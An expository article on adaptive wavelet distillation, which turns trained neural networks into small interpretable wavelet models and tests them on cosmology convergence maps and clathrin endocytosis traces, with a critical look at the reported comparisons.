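# Adaptive Wavelet Distillation: How Bin Yu's Group Turns Neural Networks into Interpretable Wavelet Models

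## What the method does and the tools it builds on

Adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD) turns a trained neural network into a much smaller statistical model that scientists can interpret. Wooseok Ha, Chandan Singh, Francois Lanusse, Srigokul Upadhyayula and Bin Yu introduced it in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Lanusse worked at AIM, a French astrophysics laboratory, and the others worked at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers use the network to shape a wavelet, a short wave-like function for describing signals, and then build a small predictive model on that wavelet. In both scientific problems they tried, a wavelet model with a handful of fitted numbers predicted better than the network it came from.

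### The cosmology problem behind it

AWD grew out of an attempt to understand a neural network that estimated Ω_m, the total matter density of the universe, from convergence maps. These are maps of projected mass, which astronomers infer from how matter bends the light of distant galaxies. In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) trained the network on 100,000 simulated maps. They then wanted to know what it had learned, partly because a network trained on simulations can come to rely on numerical artifacts of the simulation, and its accuracy on more simulated maps would not reveal the problem.

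The usual tools for interpreting a network give every pixel an importance score. These scores help very little with a convergence map, because neighboring pixels carry nearly the same information, which makes the score for any one of them somewhat arbitrary, and a single pixel means nothing in cosmology. Cosmologists describe these maps by how much structure they contain at each scale, or by their peaks. Singh and colleagues warned that scores for raw features "may be unintelligible or even misleading", and they scored frequency bands instead. Importance peaked at roughly the scale of galaxy clusters, which are very sensitive to Ω_m. In universes with less matter, importance did not concentrate at any one scale, and they took this as a sign that the network was using another source of information there.

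A frequency band covers the whole map, though, so its score identifies a scale but not a location. The 2020 paper had already suggested a next step, in which the transformation could have adjustable parameters tuned to give a sparse description, and it listed wavelets among the candidates. Yu's later talk abstract, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks towards Trustworthiness* (2023), confirms that interpreting networks for the cosmology problem led the group to AWD.

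The second problem, from cell biology, is to predict from the changing brightness of the protein clathrin whether a cell will succeed in taking in a piece of material. It differs usefully from the cosmology problem because it uses time series instead of images and starts from another kind of network. Yu's abstract calls it an "external validating" problem, but it was external only to the cosmology, since the same group chose the problem, built the network and tested the method on it. Ha, Singh and Yu (2021) mention in *Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations*, a blog post about the work, that they had spent years building the cell-biology network.

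### Black boxes and distillation

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it and applies a non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error. The cosmology network, a standard image model called ResNet-18, has about ten million weights. Anyone with the file can look up every weight, but people call such a model a black box because the list does not explain how the model reaches its predictions.

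Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave two reasons why a network's hidden units are hard to interpret. The effect of a unit in a middle layer depends on all the other units in that layer, so its role can't be described in isolation. A network's accuracy can also depend on a very large number of weak regularities, and nothing inside the network distinguishes the real ones from accidents of the training sample. Frosst and Hinton concluded that it was better to use the network to help train a second, more interpretable model than to keep trying to interpret the units.

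Distillation transfers what a large trained model (the teacher) has learned into a simpler one (the student). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it mainly to reduce computation, by compressing a collection of models into one that is easier to deploy. To use distillation for interpretability, researchers choose a student that people can understand.

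Frosst and Hinton chose a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short sequence of branching decisions. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their tree classified 94.45% of test images correctly when trained on the true labels alone, and 96.76% when trained on a mix of the labels and the network's predictions. The network scored 99.21%. Distillation closed about half the gap, but using the readable tree instead of the network still meant losing 2.45 percentage points of accuracy.

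Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used an additive model as the student. This model has one curve per input feature, and its output is the sum of the contributions from each curve. They fitted the curves to minimize the squared difference between the student's output and the network's. They then measured fidelity (how well the student reproduces the teacher) separately from accuracy (how well it predicts the real outcome). The distinction matters for AWD because a student can be more accurate than its teacher only if some of their predictions differ.

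Both of these students learned at least partly by copying the teacher's outputs. In AWD, the network instead supplies scores for how much each part of the signal mattered. Those scores shape the wavelet, and a small model on top of the wavelet learns the outcome from the data. This gives the student no built-in reason to perform worse than its teacher, but it doesn't guarantee better performance.

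### Attribution and saliency

Researchers call such a score an attribution. It measures how much one input feature mattered to a model's prediction. AWD mostly uses saliency, the simplest of many attribution methods, which takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the feature. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the output by 0.05, the pixel's saliency is 5. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used saliency to highlight the areas of a picture that counted toward a given class.

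Gradient saliency takes little compute, but a known weakness is that it measures sensitivity at one point, which can differ from the feature's total contribution. For example, if a model's output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, the saliency at x = 2 is zero because small changes in x don't affect the output. Yet setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

### Wavelets, worked on four numbers

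A wavelet rises and falls around zero over a short stretch and then dies away. Stretching and shifting one such function ψ, the mother wavelet, produces a whole family:

ψⱼₙ(t) = 2^(−j/2) · ψ(2^(−j) t − n)

Here j sets the scale, with the width doubling at each step, and n sets the position. A wavelet coefficient is the sum of the point-by-point products of the signal and one member of the family. A coefficient far from zero means the signal resembles the wavelet or its negative at that position and width.

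In practice a computer never handles ψ itself. It works with two short lists of numbers, the lowpass filter h, which keeps the smooth part of a signal, and the highpass filter g, which keeps the detail. One round of the transform slides both filters along the signal a in steps of two:

smooth[p] = Σₙ h[n − 2p] · a[n]  and  detail[p] = Σₙ g[n − 2p] · a[n]

The detail numbers are the wavelet coefficients at the finest scale. Running the same two filters over the smooth numbers gives the coefficients at the next scale, and so on. Each round handles half as many numbers as the one before, so the total work is proportional to the length of the signal.

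The oldest and simplest case is the Haar wavelet, with h = (1/√2, 1/√2) and g = (1/√2, −1/√2). Apart from the scaling, h adds two neighbors and g subtracts them. Take the signal (4, 4, 4, 0), which is flat and then drops:

| Pair | Smooth coefficient | Detail coefficient | Rebuilt pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | (4 + 4)/√2 = 5.66 | (4 − 4)/√2 = 0 | (5.66 + 0)/√2 = 4 and (5.66 − 0)/√2 = 4 |
| 4, 0 | (4 + 0)/√2 = 2.83 | (4 − 0)/√2 = 2.83 | (2.83 + 2.83)/√2 = 4 and (2.83 − 2.83)/√2 = 0 |

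The detail coefficient is zero where the signal is flat and 2.83 where it drops. The last column recovers the original exactly, although the decimals shown are rounded. A second round on the smooth numbers (5.66, 2.83) gives a smooth value of 6 and a detail of 2, which reflects the higher average of the signal's first half. The two rounds turn the four original numbers into 6, 2, 0 and 2.83 without losing information.

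Suppose a network's output is the average of the first half of the signal minus the average of the second half. Saliency on the raw signal gives four scores, two of +½ and two of −½, and a reader has to work out what they have in common. In Haar coefficients, the same output is the second-round detail coefficient, so one score is 1 and the other three are 0. The explanation is then a single coefficient with a scale and a position.

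Wavelets are useful for interpretation largely because each coefficient describes the signal at a particular location and scale, so it can correspond to something a scientist would recognize, such as a peak of a certain width. A well-chosen wavelet also gives a sparse representation, meaning that most coefficients are near zero and can be ignored. The signal can be reconstructed exactly from its coefficients. The group's scoring technique, TRIM (transformation importance), relies on this to measure how much a coefficient matters, because the network accepts only the raw signal. For images, the filters run along the rows and then the columns, and the detail coefficients separate into horizontal, vertical and diagonal structure.

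Whether a wavelet gives a short explanation depends on how well it matches what the network responds to. If the network in the example responded instead to the drop between the second and third numbers, which belong to different pairs, the explanation would need two non-zero scores on the raw signal but three in Haar coefficients.

When h has two numbers, Haar's is the only choice that meets the mathematical conditions for a valid wavelet, so there is no room to improve. Longer filters leave some freedom. AWD usually starts from Daubechies 5 (DB5), a standard wavelet whose h has ten numbers. As with Haar, reversing h and flipping every second sign gives the highpass filter, so learning a wavelet of this length means learning ten numbers.

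Ha and colleagues count those ten numbers as the size of their cosmology model, and the same ten plus 30 weights in a linear formula as the size of the cell-biology model. The blog post by Ha, Singh and Yu instead gives nine fitted parameters for cosmology, presumably the entries of a 3 × 3 filter. In her slides for the International Congress of Mathematicians, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks towards Trustworthiness*, Yu (2022) gave the size as four filters with about a thousand coefficients, compared with ten million parameters in the ResNet. Even by this largest count, the wavelet model is thousands of times smaller than the ResNet.

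### Earlier wavelets that adapt to data

Most people who use wavelets pick one from a library or design one by hand, as *Neural network compression via learnable wavelet transforms* (2020) describes. Researchers had learned wavelet filters from data before AWD. In *Learning optimal wavelet bases using a neural network approach* (2017), Søgaard fitted the filters by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, and wrote the conditions for a valid wavelet as penalties.

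The most closely related work is Recoskie and Mann's *Learning Sparse Wavelet Representations* (2018). They built a network that transforms a signal into wavelet coefficients and back, with the filters as its only adjustable weights. Their objective rewarded accurate reconstruction and sparse coefficients, and it penalized filters that deviated from the wavelet conditions. They tested the network on synthetic sine, square and sawtooth waves and on piano recordings. The network learned a different wavelet for each type of data, and these wavelets looked much like traditional ones derived analytically.

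That objective does not include an outcome, so the filters adapt to whatever is common in the signals, which need not be what matters for a prediction. For example, a convergence map may contain a lot of structure that hardly changes with Ω_m, and a wavelet fitted only to the maps would use its ten numbers to describe that structure efficiently. AWD keeps the three parts of Recoskie and Mann's objective, with stricter wavelet conditions, and adds a term that favors wavelets in which few coefficients matter to the trained network. In their review chapter *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) identify this use of a trained model's interpretations as the key difference from existing techniques.

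Ha and colleagues claim to be the first to use wavelets for interpretable distillation and the first to improve a wavelet with the interpretations of an already trained model. They were not the first to use information about an outcome to learn wavelets. The 2020 compression paper trains wavelet filters inside a neural network and adds the wavelet penalties to the network's ordinary loss, so the prediction task influences the filters. In that paper, however, the wavelet is one component of a network that remains a black box.

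## How a trained network is distilled into a wavelet

### Scoring coefficients with TRIM

TRIM, from the 2020 paper by Singh and colleagues, scores wavelet coefficients by putting the inverse transform in front of the trained network f. The result is a new function of the coefficients w:

f′(w) = f(Ψ⁻¹w)

Ψ is the wavelet transform, and Ψ⁻¹ rebuilds the signal from its coefficients. The network is unchanged. f′ gives the same output for the coefficients of a signal x as f gives for x, and any attribution method that works on f also works on f′. With saliency, a coefficient's score is how fast the output changes as one adds more of the wavelet at that scale and position to the signal.

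While AWD is still adjusting the filters, Ψ⁻¹ may not invert Ψ exactly, and the rebuilt signal x′ then differs slightly from x. The gradient would describe the network's behavior at x′, which, as Singh and colleagues point out in their review chapter, may be unlike the data the network learned from. TRIM therefore adds the residual r = x − x′ back in, as a constant:

f′(w) = f(Ψ⁻¹w + r)

The network then always receives the real signal, and the scores still refer to the coefficients.

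### Why a small sum of scores picks out a good wavelet

A network that takes a signal of four numbers, as before, might output the drop within the second pair, f(x) = x₃ − x₄. The saliency scores of the raw values are (0, 0, 1, −1), and their absolute values add up to 2. In Haar coefficients, the same output is √2·d₂, where d₂ is the second detail coefficient of the first round. For the signal (4, 4, 4, 0), d₂ is about 2.83, and √2 × 2.83 ≈ 4, which matches x₃ − x₄. So d₂ has a score of √2, the other three coefficients have scores of 0, and the sum falls to about 1.41.

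The sum falls because the scores have become more concentrated. For an orthonormal wavelet, the kind AWD searches for, the saliency scores of the coefficients are the wavelet transform of the raw gradient, and that transform preserves the sum of squares. In this example, the sum of squares is 1² + 1² = 2 before and (√2)² = 2 after. When the sum of squares is fixed, the sum of absolute values is smallest when only one score is nonzero and largest when all the scores have equal magnitude.

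A badly matched wavelet increases the sum. The drop between the second and third numbers, f(x) = x₂ − x₃, needs three Haar coefficients, whose scores have sizes 1, 0.71 and 0.71. They total 2.41, compared with 2 for the raw scores. A procedure that minimizes the sum would keep Haar for the first network and search for a different wavelet for the second.

### The objective

Ha and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem with three parts:

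L(h, g) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + (1/m) Σᵢ W(h, g, xᵢ; λ) + γ Σᵢ ‖TRIM(Ψxᵢ)‖₁

The sums run over m example signals xᵢ, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The optimization changes only the lowpass filter h and the highpass filter g, so the network's weights stay fixed.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, compares each signal with its reconstruction x̂ᵢ so that the coefficients keep all the information in the signal.

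W is the wavelet loss. It contains a sparsity penalty, λ‖Ψxᵢ‖₁, which favors filters that describe the signals with few large coefficients. The rest of W is a set of squared penalties, each of which is zero when the filters meet one condition for a valid orthogonal wavelet:

- Σ h[n] = √2. On a flat signal, h returns the same flat signal scaled by √2, as an averaging filter should.
- Σ g[n] = 0. Flat stretches of a signal produce no detail coefficients.
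- ‖h‖² = 1. The squares of h's entries add up to 1, which fixes the filter's overall size.
- |ĥ(w)|² + |ĥ(w + π)|² = 2 at every frequency w, where ĥ is the Fourier transform of h. Whatever h lets through only weakly, g picks up, so no frequency gets lost or counted twice. The program checks this at N frequencies, where N is the length of h.
- Σₙ h[n]h[n − 2k] = 1 for k = 0 and 0 for every other k. Copies of h shifted by two, four or more places are orthogonal, so they don't measure the same thing twice.

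As before, h determines the highpass filter, here written g[n] = (−1)ⁿ h[N − 1 − n]. The listed conditions are partly redundant, because the last two are equivalent when they hold exactly and the third is a special case of the fifth. For a filter with ten entries, they reduce to six independent equations, which leaves four degrees of freedom. This very small search space helps to explain why a learned wavelet can still look like a textbook one.

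The third term, weighted by γ, is the interpretation loss, which is the sum from the Haar example taken over all the signals. The method uses one wavelet for every signal, so the result is a compromise between the scores the network gives for different signals. As written, the first two terms are averages and the third is a total, so the same γ gives this term more weight in a larger dataset.

All these conditions are penalties, which the optimizer can trade against one another. It could reduce the interpretation loss just by shrinking the filters in the inverse transform, which makes every score smaller without making the explanation any more concise. The reconstruction loss and the conditions on h's size discourage this. Ha and colleagues found that the validity penalties stayed very close to zero if they started from a known wavelet and didn't set γ too high, but that large values of γ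 could make the filters violate the wavelet conditions substantially.

The weight λ adapts the wavelet to what is common in the signals, and the weight γ adapts it to what the network responds to. On the MNIST digits, for example, raising λ moved the learned wavelet toward Haar. The researchers solved the problem for a grid of λ and γ values, using each solution as the starting point for the next, which gave them a family of candidate wavelets to choose from.

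### Attributions instead of predictions

The only information AWD's objective takes from the network is the size of its gradients. It includes neither the network's predictions nor the outcomes. Adding 100 to every prediction or reversing all their signs would not change the wavelet. AWD therefore uses much less information from the network than ordinary distillation does.

Everything else comes from the data, when the researchers fit a simple model to the true outcomes. But if the network responds to an artifact, the interpretation loss will favor a wavelet that describes the artifact well, and the simple model can then focus on the artifact too.

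The outcomes do influence the wavelet somewhat, through the choice of λ and γ. In both scientific applications, Ha and colleagues distilled a wavelet from the network for each pair of values they tried, then chose the pair whose final model predicted best on data held out from fitting.

### A test with a known answer

Ha and colleagues tested whether AWD could recover a known wavelet, DB5, from a trained network. Each input was 64 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. To get the outcome, they transformed the input with DB5, added up three of the coefficients at a single scale with a weight of 2 each, and added a little noise (standard deviation 0.1). A fully connected network with three layers, trained on 50,000 of these examples, accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outcome on 5,000 test examples (R² above 0.99).

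The design isolates the interpretation loss fairly well. Independent standard normal inputs have the same distribution in every orthonormal basis, so neither the signals nor the sparsity penalty can be used to identify the right wavelet. Good prediction doesn't identify it either, because a linear model can predict the outcome equally well from all 64 coefficients of any invertible transform. DB5 differs from other wavelets because it concentrates the network's scores in a few coefficients. Three scores should be close to 2 and the rest close to 0, for a sum of about 6. If the same sum of squares were spread evenly over 64 coefficients, the scores would sum to almost 28.

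The researchers started from three wavelets: DB5 with random noise added, Symlet 5, and Coiflet 2. DB5 and Symlet 5 have filters of ten numbers, while Coiflet 2's has twelve. They measured the distance between each learned wavelet and DB5 after allowing for shifts and left-right flips. All three ended considerably closer to DB5 than they began, and the ones that started from noisy DB5 and Coiflet 2 were indistinguishable from it on the plot. The Coiflet 2 result is especially good because its filter is longer than DB5's.

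However, the researchers chose λ and γ by picking the values that brought the wavelet closest to DB5, and the settings that worked depended on the starting point:

| Starting wavelet | Filter length | Where AWD recovered DB5 |
|---|---|---|
| DB5 plus noise | 10 | Over a wide range of γ, whatever the value of λ |
| Symlet 5 | 10 | Only at large γ |
| Coiflet 2 | 12 | Only at small γ |

With real data, there is no known correct wavelet to compare the result with. Someone who started from Symlet 5 with a small γ, or from Coiflet 2 with a large γ, would have ended up with the wrong wavelet without knowing it from this procedure. The test shows that the objective can lead to the right wavelet, but not whether a user could tell which settings had done so. Held-out prediction error can help only if the final model is restricted to a few features, as it is in both scientific applications, because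 every wavelet predicts equally well when the model uses all the coefficients.

The test also suited saliency because the outcome is a linear function of the inputs. Its true gradient is the same everywhere, so measuring it at one point loses very little information.

### Was saliency the right choice?

The TRIM paper contains a simulation that bears on this. Singh and colleagues again used independent normal inputs, but the outcome depended on whether the strength of one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. They trained a network to predict this and checked whether each attribution method gave that frequency the highest score. Over 500 simulated datasets, the error rates were:

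| Attribution method used with TRIM | Error |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.4% |
| DeepLift | 3.6% |
| SHAP | 4.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.2% |

Contextual decomposition, an earlier method from Yu's group, splits the signal at each layer into one part from the chosen features and another from everything else. It clearly outperformed the other three methods, whose differences from one another are too small to mean much given the reported uncertainty of 0.8 to 0.9 points on each. Singh and colleagues did not test plain saliency, which AWD later used. The Fourier transform in this simulation is exactly invertible, so the errors come from the attribution methods and are weak evidence about TRIM itself.

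Ha and colleagues say in their blog post that they chose the gradient because "it's simple and seems to work". Computation is probably another reason, since one gradient calculation scores every coefficient at once. Contextual decomposition takes about as much computation as running the network once for each group of features it scores, and a cosmology map in AWD has 73,839 coefficients. But Singh and colleagues note in the review chapter that a penalty on contextual decomposition scores requires only first derivatives and much less memory than a penalty on gradients. That penalty could be practical for groups of coefficients, such as all those at one scale.

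One result in the AWD work suggests that saliency is noisier than Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. To show which parts of a cosmology map mattered, Ha and colleagues kept only the coefficients with the highest scores and rebuilt the image from them. With Integrated Gradients, 600 coefficients were enough, but with saliency they used 10,000 and the images were still noisier. Noise in individual scores may matter less for learning a wavelet, because the interpretation loss adds up scores over thousands of signals. Comparing wavelets distilled with different attribution methods would settle this, but Ha and colleagues left that to future work.

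### Costs and limits

AWD takes little computation to use but a lot to train. It requires a trained network, and distillation adds more computation. Saliency scores are already derivatives, so adjusting the filters requires second derivatives, which Ha and colleagues say takes a lot of computation for large datasets and networks. Even the synthetic experiments, with 64 inputs and a small network, took a few days on a large cloud machine, though that covers many combinations of λ and γ. For plain saliency with the residual in place, the raw gradient doesn't depend on the filters, so a program could in principle save work by computing it once for each signal and then redoing only the transform.

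Random starting filters could make the final model's predictive performance unstable, especially when the random values varied a lot. Ha and colleagues recommend starting from a known wavelet, possibly with some noise, or first running a few steps without the interpretation loss. This advice is sensible, but it means the result is partly a modification of whichever wavelet the user picked. Ha and colleagues set the number of scales from knowledge of the problem and didn't tune it.

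A more basic limit is that a wavelet transform is a single linear layer. AWD can find good features, but it can't reproduce a network that combines features non-linearly unless the simple model on top happens to supply the right combination. Ha and colleagues suggest extending the method to natural images by borrowing from the scattering transform, which alternates wavelets with a simple non-linear step. The signals must also have structure at several scales, and Ha and colleagues expect no benefit for text or DNA sequences. The teacher can be any model for which attributions can be computed.

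### Wavelets and attribution since AWD

Most of the later work in this area explains a network with a fixed wavelet. The method closest to TRIM is the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) applies to images, audio and 3D volumes. Its basic score is the absolute value of the gradient of the network's output with respect to each wavelet coefficient, computed through the inverse transform. Apart from the residual, this is TRIM with saliency. The paper cites neither TRIM nor AWD, and Kasmi and colleagues seem to have arrived at the score independently. WAM then smooths the scores, either by averaging them over noisy copies of the input or with Integrated Gradients.

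They tested WAM by deleting the highest-scoring features first and measuring how fast the network's confidence fell, and by inserting them first into a blank input and measuring how fast it rose. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the Integrated Gradients version of WAM clearly beat the pixel methods. It scored 0.447 on insertion, compared with 0.364 for the best pixel method, and 0.049 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.113 for the best pixel method. The other results were more mixed. For volumes, plain saliency beat WAM on insertion, and for audio, ordinary Integrated Gradients was far better on deletion.

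WAM leaves the choice of wavelet to the user. Kasmi and colleagues compared Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets and found identical insertion and deletion scores for images and volumes. Learning a wavelet can still be useful, because those scores don't measure what AWD optimizes. The sum of absolute attributions does depend on the wavelet, as the Haar example shows. Kasmi and colleagues also say that what a coefficient means in terms of edges or textures depends on the wavelet, which matters to a scientist who wants to know what shape a network responds to.

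CartoonX, which Kolek and colleagues published in 2022, searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that keeps the classifier's output about the same when random values replace all the others. It learns a new mask for every image and keeps the wavelet fixed, whereas AWD's sparsity penalty changes the wavelet for the whole dataset. *RW-Net* (2025) adapts CartoonX's approach to train a classifier for 3D point clouds. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, mask groups of coefficients many times to estimate, without gradients, how much of the variation in the output each group accounts for. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, score frequencies instead of wavelet coefficients, and report that this selects features better than scoring locations in the image.

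The most recent example, from November 2026, is *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026), which explains classifiers of microscope slides with more than a billion pixels, using only the classifier's outputs. The method narrows down the important regions step by step and estimates the effect of the remaining ones from random masks, with a penalty that favors effects that are sparse either patch by patch or in Haar coefficients. It needed a median of 176 classifier runs per slide. The penalty is close to AWD's interpretation loss, which for saliency in effect favors a map of raw scores that is sparse in the wavelet basis. Danese and colleagues keep the Haar wavelet fixed and fit the map, whereas AWD takes the map from the network and fits the wavelet.

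Researchers have also continued to train wavelets inside networks. *WavSpA* (2022) trains them as part of a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a separate wavelet for each of 128 hidden dimensions in a layer. The learned wavelets were almost always less symmetric than the Daubechies wavelet they started from. *Signal Detection Method for OTFS System* similarly trains filters for radio signals, starting from Symlet 4. As in the 2020 compression paper, training adjusts the wavelet to reduce the prediction error, and the wavelet remains one part of a larger network.

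Other groups seem to have rarely used AWD directly, although its software package, Yu-Group's *Adaptive wavelets*, has been easy to get and can fit a wavelet to data with or without a trained network. The one clear case of outside reuse is zfyre's *Learning Sparse Wavelet Representation*, a small, undated programming project that cites the AWD paper and learns filters by reconstructing one-dimensional signals. It uses no teacher network, so it leaves out the interpretation loss.

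## Results in cosmology and cell biology

Most of the evidence for AWD comes from the two applications in the original paper. In each, Ha and colleagues tested different wavelets in the same small model, so the benefit of the learned wavelet is fairly easy to judge, but it is harder to tell whether the small model outperformed the neural network.

### Matter density from simulated maps

The maps come from MassiveNuS, a public suite of simulated universes. Ha and colleagues used ten simulation settings, with 10,000 maps for each. Ω_m ranges from 0.2023 to 0.4159 across the settings, and the mass of neutrinos and the strength of the initial density fluctuations also vary. Each map covers a patch of sky about 3.4 degrees across and has 256 × 256 pixels, each 0.8 arcminutes wide.

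In their 2020 study of a network trained on these maps, Singh and colleagues found that importance peaked near ℓ = 10,000. The multipole, ℓ, is higher for finer structure, and a wave at ℓ = 10,000 is about 2.2 arcminutes long, or less than three pixels. They suggested that the peak falls there because coarser structure varies too much by chance from map to map, while the simulations lose detail at the finest scales. The study did not establish what kind of structure the network responded to at that scale.

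Peaks were a good candidate. A peak is a pixel brighter than all its neighbors, and a standard way to summarize a convergence map is to count its peaks by height. Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018), in *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, trained image networks on simulated maps and inspected the 32 first-layer filters of one network. One filter closely resembled the Laplace filter, which subtracts a weighted average of the eight surrounding pixels from the central one. For a peak of 0.5 surrounded by pixels of 0.3, it gives 0.2 before scaling. Another resembled one of the two filters in the Roberts cross, each of which subtracts one pixel from its diagonal neighbor in a 2 × 2 block.

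Both filters measure steepness, so Ribli and colleagues counted peaks by steepness instead of height. On sharp, noiseless maps, the typical error in Ω_m was 0.0112 when counting by height and 0.0055 with their network. Counting by steepness reduced it to 0.0047 with the Laplace filter and 0.0043 with the Roberts cross. So a simple model built from a network's filters had beaten the network three years before AWD. Ribli and colleagues thought this might be because a network of this type can't explicitly build a histogram or carry out a likelihood analysis.

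In *Machine learning uncovers new cosmological information*, a commentary on their paper, Haiman (2018) considered the interpretation especially significant. He argued that cosmologists would not trust new evidence about dark energy from a network unless they understood the physical origin of the information.

AWD replaces the filters that Ribli and colleagues picked out by eye with filters learned from the whole network's attributions. The rest of the procedure is theirs. The program finds the peaks on a map, applies the filters at each one, and sorts the results into a histogram with counts c. For each simulated setting, the training maps supply a mean histogram μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the counts vary together. The program then computes a distance to each setting:

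d = (c − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c − μ)

The prediction is the Ω_m of the setting with the smallest distance.

For images, the learned wavelet provides four filters, one for smoothing and three for detail. Most of their weight lay in a 3 × 3 block, so Ha and colleagues kept only that block to match the size of the Laplace filter. The trimmed filters generally no longer meet the conditions for a valid wavelet, so the final predictor uses pieces of a wavelet rather than a wavelet transform.

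The errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE) on the test maps, multiplied by 100. The uncertainties come from resampling the results 10,000 times. Yu added the figure for peak height in her 2022 slides.

| Model | RMSE × 100 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Peak counting with AWD filters | 1.029 | 0.033 |
| ResNet (the teacher) | 1.156 | 0.024 |
| Peak counting with Roberts cross | 1.259 | 0.039 |
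| Peak counting with AWD, no interpretation loss | 1.354 | 0.047 |
| Peak counting with Laplace | 1.369 | 0.047 |
| Peak counting with DB5 | 1.569 | 0.048 |
| Peak counting by height | 1.609 | not given |

AWD's error is 11% lower than the ResNet's and 34% lower than that of DB5, the wavelet it started from. DB5 also has four filters but does barely better than plain peak heights, so having more filters can't explain AWD's result.

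The learned filters are symmetric and resemble the matched filters that cosmologists had used to find peaks. A matched filter has roughly the shape of the object it is meant to detect, so it responds most strongly where that object appears. Ha and colleagues expected the number, height and shape of peaks to carry much of the information about Ω_m.

They rebuilt maps from the 600 highest-scoring wavelet coefficients, and these maps showed both bright peaks and dark voids. When they kept the 600 most important pixels instead, the maps showed isolated dots at the peaks and missed the voids. They needed more than 10,000 pixels to get a picture of similar quality, which they seem to have judged by eye.

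### The comparison with the ResNet

Ha and colleagues also report an R² of 0.92 for the ResNet, which doesn't match its RMSE of 0.01156 in the table. The ten values of Ω_m have a standard deviation of 0.0586, so if the test set contains equal numbers of maps for each value, that RMSE implies an R² of about 0.96. An R² of 0.92 would imply an RMSE of about 0.0166, higher than any in the table. Singh and colleagues had reported the same R² in 2020, so it may belong to an earlier network. RMSE is the better measure here because it is available for every model.

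The RMSE comparison gives peak counting an advantage, because peak counting can only output one of the ten simulated values, and the correct value is always among them. The ResNet learned to output a continuous number. If the true value is 0.4159 and the ResNet predicts 0.405, its error is 0.0109, while a peak-counting model that picks the right setting has an error of zero.

Rounding each ResNet prediction to the nearest of the ten values would be a simple correction. If the ResNet's errors were normally distributed with the same spread at every setting, rounding would reduce its RMSE from 1.156 to about 1.07 (both times 100). That would remove roughly two-thirds of AWD's lead and leave a difference about the size of the uncertainty. The real reduction could be smaller, because the ResNet trained on only those ten values and may have partly learned them. Still, AWD's lower RMSE doesn't establish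 that the small model extracts more information from a map than the ResNet does. The small model, as built, also can't return an Ω_m of 0.23, because no simulated setting lies between 0.2023 and 0.2597.

The comparison with the Laplace and Roberts cross filters is also uneven because of how the histogram bins were set. Ha and colleagues chose the histogram range for the wavelet filters by checking predictions on held-out maps, but for the other two they kept the settings of Ribli and colleagues, with bins 0.01 wide from 0 to 0.22. Those settings were for maps with 0.2-arcminute pixels. Ribli and colleagues found that gradients grow with pixel size, and they widened the bins in proportion, up to 0.02 at 2 arcminutes. The same rule would give about 0.013 for the maps in the AWD paper. The difference in bin width may not matter much, since small changes made no noticeable difference in Ribli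 and colleagues' tests, but tuning the bins for all the filters would have been easy.

AWD outperforms both DB5 and AWD without the interpretation loss by a wide margin. These are the fairest comparisons in the table because all three methods use wavelet filters in the same procedure.

The count of ten parameters is also too low, because the model has to store a mean histogram and a covariance matrix for each setting. With 22 bins, each setting needs 275 distinct numbers, for a total of 2,750 even with only one histogram per map. That is still far fewer than ten million weights, and a cosmologist can plot every histogram.

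### Predicting successful endocytosis

Clathrin-mediated endocytosis is the main process by which cells take in material. Clathrin gathers on the inside of the cell membrane and forms a coated pit, which deepens and pinches off as a small bubble called a vesicle. The cell then removes the coat. Some pits, called abortive pits, fall apart before they pinch off. Clathrin is present in these too, so detecting it isn't enough to tell whether a vesicle will form.

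The protein auxilin is a better marker. The review *Complexity of Clathrin Coat Dynamics in Endocytosis* (2026) explains that auxilin binds to clathrin and recruits a second protein that takes the coat apart. *Dynamics of Auxilin 1 and GAK in clathrin-mediated traffic* (2020), by Kangmin He, Eli Song, Srigokul Upadhyayula and colleagues, reports that this happens as soon as the vesicle is complete. Ha and colleagues used data from that paper, which came from cells gene-edited to make fluorescent versions of clathrin and auxilin. If a model could recognize success from clathrin alone, biologists would not need to tag auxilin as well.

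Each example is a clathrin trace of 40 brightness values, and the outcome is the average brightness of auxilin at the same spot. Ha and colleagues split the traces at random into 2,936 for training and 1,005 for testing. The teacher is an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, with one recurrent layer of 40 units. The student takes the six largest wavelet coefficients at each of five scales and combines these 30 numbers in a linear formula. Taking the largest coefficients means that the timing of an event within the trace doesn't matter. It also adds a non-linear step, which the wavelet transform lacks.

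| Model | R² | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AWD | 0.262 | 0.0002 s |
| LSTM (the teacher) | 0.237 | 0.0449 s |
| AWD without interpretation loss | 0.231 | 0.0002 s |
| DB5 | 0.197 | 0.0002 s |

AWD and DB5 are both more than 200 times faster than the LSTM, so the speed comes from using a small model rather than from distillation.

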